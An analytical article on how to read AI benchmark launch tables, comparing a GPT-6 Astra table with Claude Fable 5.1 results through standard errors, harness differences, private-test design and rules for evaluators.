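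### Tests that are partly private

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the marking rules. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Their case for secrecy comes from economic models in which a test-maker sets the rules and a developer then decides where to put its effort. If the developer knows that a coding test contains only Python bugs, it can gain by neglecting everything else. If a cautious developer knows only that the test will cover one of several kinds of programming, it will work on all of them. The result depends on the models' assumptions, and openness can be better when the effort a test rewards is real improvement.

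The SAT, the US college admissions test, works in roughly this way. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence that a higher score predicts more useful work. The US government tests face-recognition software in a similar way, keeping the images hidden and publishing detailed reports. A private AI test is harder to protect because the tester usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, as ARC Prize found with Fable 5.

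Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks. OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-Bench Pro only because they could read its tasks. A private test would need its own auditors, and its maintainers could release old questions after replacing them.

### Sealing a score before revealing the model

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose a way to prove that an AI grader set its score for an answer before the developer's name was revealed. The grader combines the score with a secret random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. It publishes the code on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. After the developer's name is revealed, the grader publishes the score and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. The random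 number is included because an observer could otherwise work out a score out of 100 from the code by trying every possible score.

The paper's evidence that graders need the author's name hidden is weak. Seven models marked other models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. For the two broad groups of questions, the paper reports 36 pairings of a grading model with an answering model. The name made a statistically significant difference in three of them, when chance alone would produce about two. The effects were larger on some political questions, but those results come from dividing a small set of questions into still smaller groups.

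The method also solves only a small part of the problem. It can't show that the questions are sound or that the answers came from the model on sale, and a grader might recognise a model's style without being told its name. The method may be more useful for private tests. An evaluator could publish a code for its full set of questions before a launch and release the questions a year later, proving that it hadn't changed them to help or hurt anyone. A developer could likewise publish a code for its list of planned benchmarks, although it could still run benchmarks privately before choosing which to list.

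### Rules for evaluators

In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that included a pledge to work with independent outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no uniform rules govern this work and that evaluators face conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

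Common rules could require evaluators to announce each project when it starts, disclose who paid for it and who could edit the report, and publish by a fixed date. They could also limit what a company may redact. METR has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for standardised public testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. These checks suit mathematics and some software, where a program can verify a proof, better than office work, where people may disagree about whether the result is good.

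Rules for evaluators can't make up for poor tests. Reuel told NPR that researchers still don't know how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI well, and that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation. An evaluator might therefore follow every rule in a strict standard for agentic tests and still measure the wrong thing. Standards for reporting the harness, the number of runs and any conflicts of interest could be introduced before the tests improve. But the companies' pledge concerns safety practices, so a developer could honour it without letting anyone check its coding scores.

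## One launch table weighed row by row

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. The figures here come from a copy of the post dated September 5, 2026, two days after launch. By then OpenAI had reversed one of its launch-day changes, returning Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score to 87.8%. By September 10, it had also raised Claude Fable 5's score on that test from 87.8% to 90.2%, a difference of one problem out of 41.

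Thirteen rows have no competitor's score. In the other 27, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. Most of the narrowest leads are too small to mean much, while some of the large ones are well supported.

### How large a gap has to be

The standard error of a single score isn't enough for comparing two models, because both scores contain chance error. The standard error of the difference is:

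√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results across tasks. r is 0 if knowing which tasks one model solved doesn't help you predict which ones the other solved, and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks. Launch tables don't give r, but tasks that are hard for one strong model tend to be hard for others, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

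Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, each with a standard error of 6.1 points. The standard error of the 2.1-point difference is 8.6 points if the two scores are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 6.1 points if r = 0.5.

| Test | Items | Astra compared with | Gap | Standard error, r = 0 | Standard error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol | +20.6 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
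| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Claude Fable 5.1 | +2.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.3 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | Claude Fable 5.1 | −7.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

These errors are for single runs. Averaging several runs would shrink them somewhat, but OpenAI doesn't give run counts or margins of error.

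Based on the last column, a reader with no prior opinion should be over 99% confident that Astra is better than Sol at the kind of work in Terminal-Bench, but only about 63% confident that Astra is better than Fable 5.1. Both comparisons use the same Astra score.

Anthropic gives a much smaller standard error for its own Terminal-Bench scores, 1.6 to 2 points. It ran Fable 5.1 on each task 15 times, and its figure matches what the formula gives if you treat those 990 attempts as 990 different tasks. An error that small may be fair for comparing models on these 66 tasks, but repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from which tasks happened to be included in the test.

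### Coding

OpenAI assembled the Terminal-Bench row from several sources. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's score with safeguards on. The scores for Sol and Fable 5 match the public leaderboard, where each model runs in its own developer's harness. That is a reasonable way to compare products, but it doesn't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's.

The leaderboard has since tested both new models. OpenAI and Anthropic both help pay for its runs, according to Terminal-Bench, so neither has an obvious advantage. The later scores below come from results Snorkel AI hosts for Terminal-Bench and its science version.

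| Test | Model | OpenAI's launch table | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 40.0% |

Astra's Terminal-Bench score held up, and so did its large gain over Sol. Its lead over Fable 5.1 shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3. Both leads are smaller than the leaderboard's margins for run-to-run variation, which are 2.8 points for Astra and 3.8 for Fable 5.1. The full leaderboard run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $6,200 for Fable 5.1, and that difference is a better reason to choose Astra than its rank.

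On the science version, OpenAI's table understated Astra's lead. Fable 5.1's leaderboard score is 12.6 points below the one Anthropic published, or about nine of the 70 tasks. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since both testers used a 70-task set and Anthropic had come within about 3 points of the leaderboard for two older models. Safeguards may explain part of it. Anthropic explains in its launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, that when safeguards blocked a biology task, Claude Opus 5 completed it. If the leaderboard counted those tasks as failures, Fable 5.1 would score lower there.

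Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself is fairly sound. Its makers fixed 19 tasks for this version and removed eight, including two whose solutions had become public. But Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same tasks and updated grading programs, so at least some of the grading in 4.0 needed repair.

Astra's gain over Sol is much smaller on an older version of the test. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which uses one harness for every model, has Astra at 87.3%, Sol at 85.8% and Fable 5.1 at 85.0%. Sol could already do most of those tasks, so Astra had little room to improve. The gap between the two new models, Astra and Fable 5.1, is also small enough that independent testers can easily disagree about which one leads. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* puts Fable 5.1 ahead, at 91.4% to Astra's 89.9%.

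DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 original programming tasks. Astra's score of 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 73.8% are unusually comparable. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* credits both scores to Datacurve, which ran each model four times on every task in the same harness. The 0.3-point lead is one or two successes in about 452 attempts, so the models are tied.

The other scores in that row are less comparable. Fable 5.1's 67.4% is Anthropic's own average over five runs, and Sol's 72.7% comes from OpenAI's earlier launch. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 73.7%, but Anthropic published 68.8%, apparently for the same model, on the day it released Opus 5. If Fable 5.1 gained the same 4.9 points under the conditions behind OpenAI's figure, it would score 72.3%, and Astra's lead over it would shrink from 6.7 points to 1.8.

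Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's grading programs as checking what the software does, not whether it matches one implementation. Anthropic, however, says it reviewed Fable 5.1's failures and found hidden tests that rejected valid or more rigorous solutions. That may well be true, but the finding is convenient for Anthropic because its new model scored below its old one.

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". One of Oh's checks is whether a leader wins more than 60% of the tasks behind its average, and the same check works for the six coding rows. Astra beats Sol in all six, and Fable 5.1 in all five where OpenAI gives a score for it. But it beats Opus 5 in only three of five and Fable 5 in only three of six. Astra's net lead over Opus 5, summed across the rows, is 5.4 points, and 5.3 of those come from Terminal-Bench. The rows support the claim that Astra is a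 better coding model than Sol, but not that it is the best available.

### Computer use

OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for Sol on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0. The OSWorld 2.0 team ran Opus 5, and OpenAI ran its own models.

The standard error is harder to work out here because partial-credit scores vary less than pass/fail scores, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 108 tasks are in the subset. Suppose a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, r is 0.5, and the subset contains nearly all the tasks. The difference between two models would then have a standard error of about 2.9 points. Astra's 6.9-point gain over Sol would be more than twice that, while its 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 would be less than one standard error. If the subset has fewer tasks, the standard error would be larger and both differences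 would be weaker evidence.

OpenAI also says that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Those times are simulated, but a saving of nearly half would matter to most customers even if the scores were equal.

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of Astra's OSWorld score. In the strict results that Snorkel AI lists alongside Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 ranks first, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed. Astra is not in the top three and may not have been tested. OpenAI doesn't give a strict score either, so a buyer who wants a model for unattended computer use can't get the most relevant number from anyone.

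The row above it is Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, while the outside leaderboard gives it a pass rate of 34.2%. OpenAI may have counted partial credit or used a different version of the test. Whatever the reason, a customer shouldn't read 59.3% as the share of jobs that Astra will finish.

### Reasoning

Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is one of the best-confirmed figures in the table, since Artificial Analysis got almost the same score, but it is also one of the least useful for choosing a model. Astra misses about eight of the 198 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash about nine and Fable 5.1 about twelve. A few ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key could reorder them, and the next model has almost no room to show an improvement.

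Among the gaps between Astra and a rival in the table of standard errors above, the one with the strongest statistical support is on a test where Astra scored lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The gap is more than five standard errors even if r is 0.

The conditions may not have been equal, though. Anthropic capped each attempt at one million tokens, blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model seemed to have looked it up. OpenAI doesn't describe its settings for this row. A reader can be confident that the gap is far too large to be luck, but part of it may come from the tools rather than the models.

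### The index that Astra lost

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the index in the launch table even though Astra scored 61.2, below Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Opus 5 at 63.1. The older model, Sol, scored 60.9, so Astra barely improved on it by this measure. At launch, Artificial Analysis also placed Astra behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, in a comment that Willison quotes.

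This fits badly with the first line of OpenAI's post, which introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But an index depends on which tests its makers include and how they weight them. Artificial Analysis says Astra's score changed to 57 when the index moved to a new version, which could happen without any change to the model. A company that wants an agent for long terminal tasks should give the index less weight than the Terminal-Bench row.

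But OpenAI didn't choose the tests in the index, unlike most of the others in its table, so the index is a useful check on the impression that 21 leads in 27 rows create. Astra seems to have improved enormously on some long, difficult tasks but very little on the broader mix.

### Anthropic's table, two days earlier

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, before it could compare the model with Astra. The table in the launch post has nine rows from seven tests, with columns for three Anthropic models and Sol. Fable 5.1 comes first in every row.

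The system card published with Fable 5.1 includes less favorable results. The model lost to Opus 5 on two coding tests, by 0.4 and 4.7 points, to Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, and to Sol on ARC-AGI-2. The launch table omits these results and the disappointing DeepSWE score. This is selective reporting, although anyone who opened the card could find the missing results. OpenAI's table at least includes five rows that its model lost.

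Anthropic explains its methods better than OpenAI does. For both Terminal-Bench tests, it gives the harness, the number of runs, the standard error and the leaderboard's scores for its older models. OpenAI gives footnotes for some rows but no run counts. Anthropic also includes two comparisons that outsiders ran: CursorBench, from the coding company Cursor, and an office-work test from Artificial Analysis.

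When OpenAI and Anthropic report results on the same test, each company's figures sometimes favour its own models. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI tested Anthropic's models itself and got lower scores for them than Anthropic did.

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% | 59.8% |

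OpenAI's table gives Astra 63.4%, which puts it 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5 with OpenAI's figures and 0.1 ahead with Anthropic's. OpenAI says it followed the test's intended procedure, which includes a deduction for long answers, and that may explain the gap. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the difference goes the other way. Anthropic gave Sol 19.6%, more than the 18.1% in OpenAI's own table.

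Anthropic also still reports SWE-Bench Pro in its system card, with 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 64.6% for Sol. Fable's score is above the maximum implied by OpenAI's July audit of the test's broken tasks. OpenAI left the test out of Astra's table. Each company's choice favors its own model, but OpenAI's is better supported by the evidence.

### A procedure for readers

A buyer or policymaker can check the rows that matter in well under an hour.

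1. Ignore the number of wins. Pick the two or three tests closest to the work in question.
2. Read the footnotes and find out who measured each score. If the harness, safeguards or version of the test differ, treat a gap of a few points as unknown.
3. Find the number of tasks, n. For scores near the middle of the range, a lead of less than about 100/√n points is too small to rely on. That is 12 points for 66 tasks, 9 for 113 and 2 for 2,500. Near 0% or 100% a smaller lead can be enough.
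4. Look for an audit of the test. If the score is above the level that broken tasks should allow, don't use it to rank models.
5. Check the developer's system card for results missing from the launch post, and rivals' tables for tests missing from both.
6. Wait a few weeks for independent scores if the decision can wait. If it can't, trust a large gain over the developer's previous model more than a narrow lead over a competitor, provided the test conditions were the same.
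7. If two models are still tied, choose on price, speed and safeguards, or run a private test.

A private test is worth running when a wrong choice would be expensive, when the work is unlike any public benchmark, or when nobody will review the model's output. The test should use jobs the organisation has already finished, so that staff can recognise a good result, and the same harness and settings the organisation would use in practice. By the same rule of thumb, 30 tasks can reveal a difference of about 18 points, and about 100 tasks are needed to reveal a difference of 10.

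The easiest way to analyse the results is to count only the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed. If there are ten of these and one model wins nine, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 2% of the time. A split of seven to three or worse would happen about a third of the time, so after a seven-to-three result the buyer should add tasks or treat the result as a tie.

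On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, running Astra cost about $50 per task and running Fable 5.1 about $94, including any repeat attempts. At those prices, testing both models on 100 tasks would cost roughly $14,000, plus the staff time to prepare and mark them. That is too much for a small team but little for a company about to spend millions on either model. The organisation can also reuse the tasks if it keeps them private. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 19 days after Astra's launch, and it now scores higher than Astra on the same leaderboard.

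Policymakers more often need to know whether any model has passed a certain level of ability than which model ranks first. They should add the margin of error to a model's score before concluding that it falls below that level. If the total is above the level, a regulator should ask for the results on each task and have someone else repeat the test with the safeguards off.
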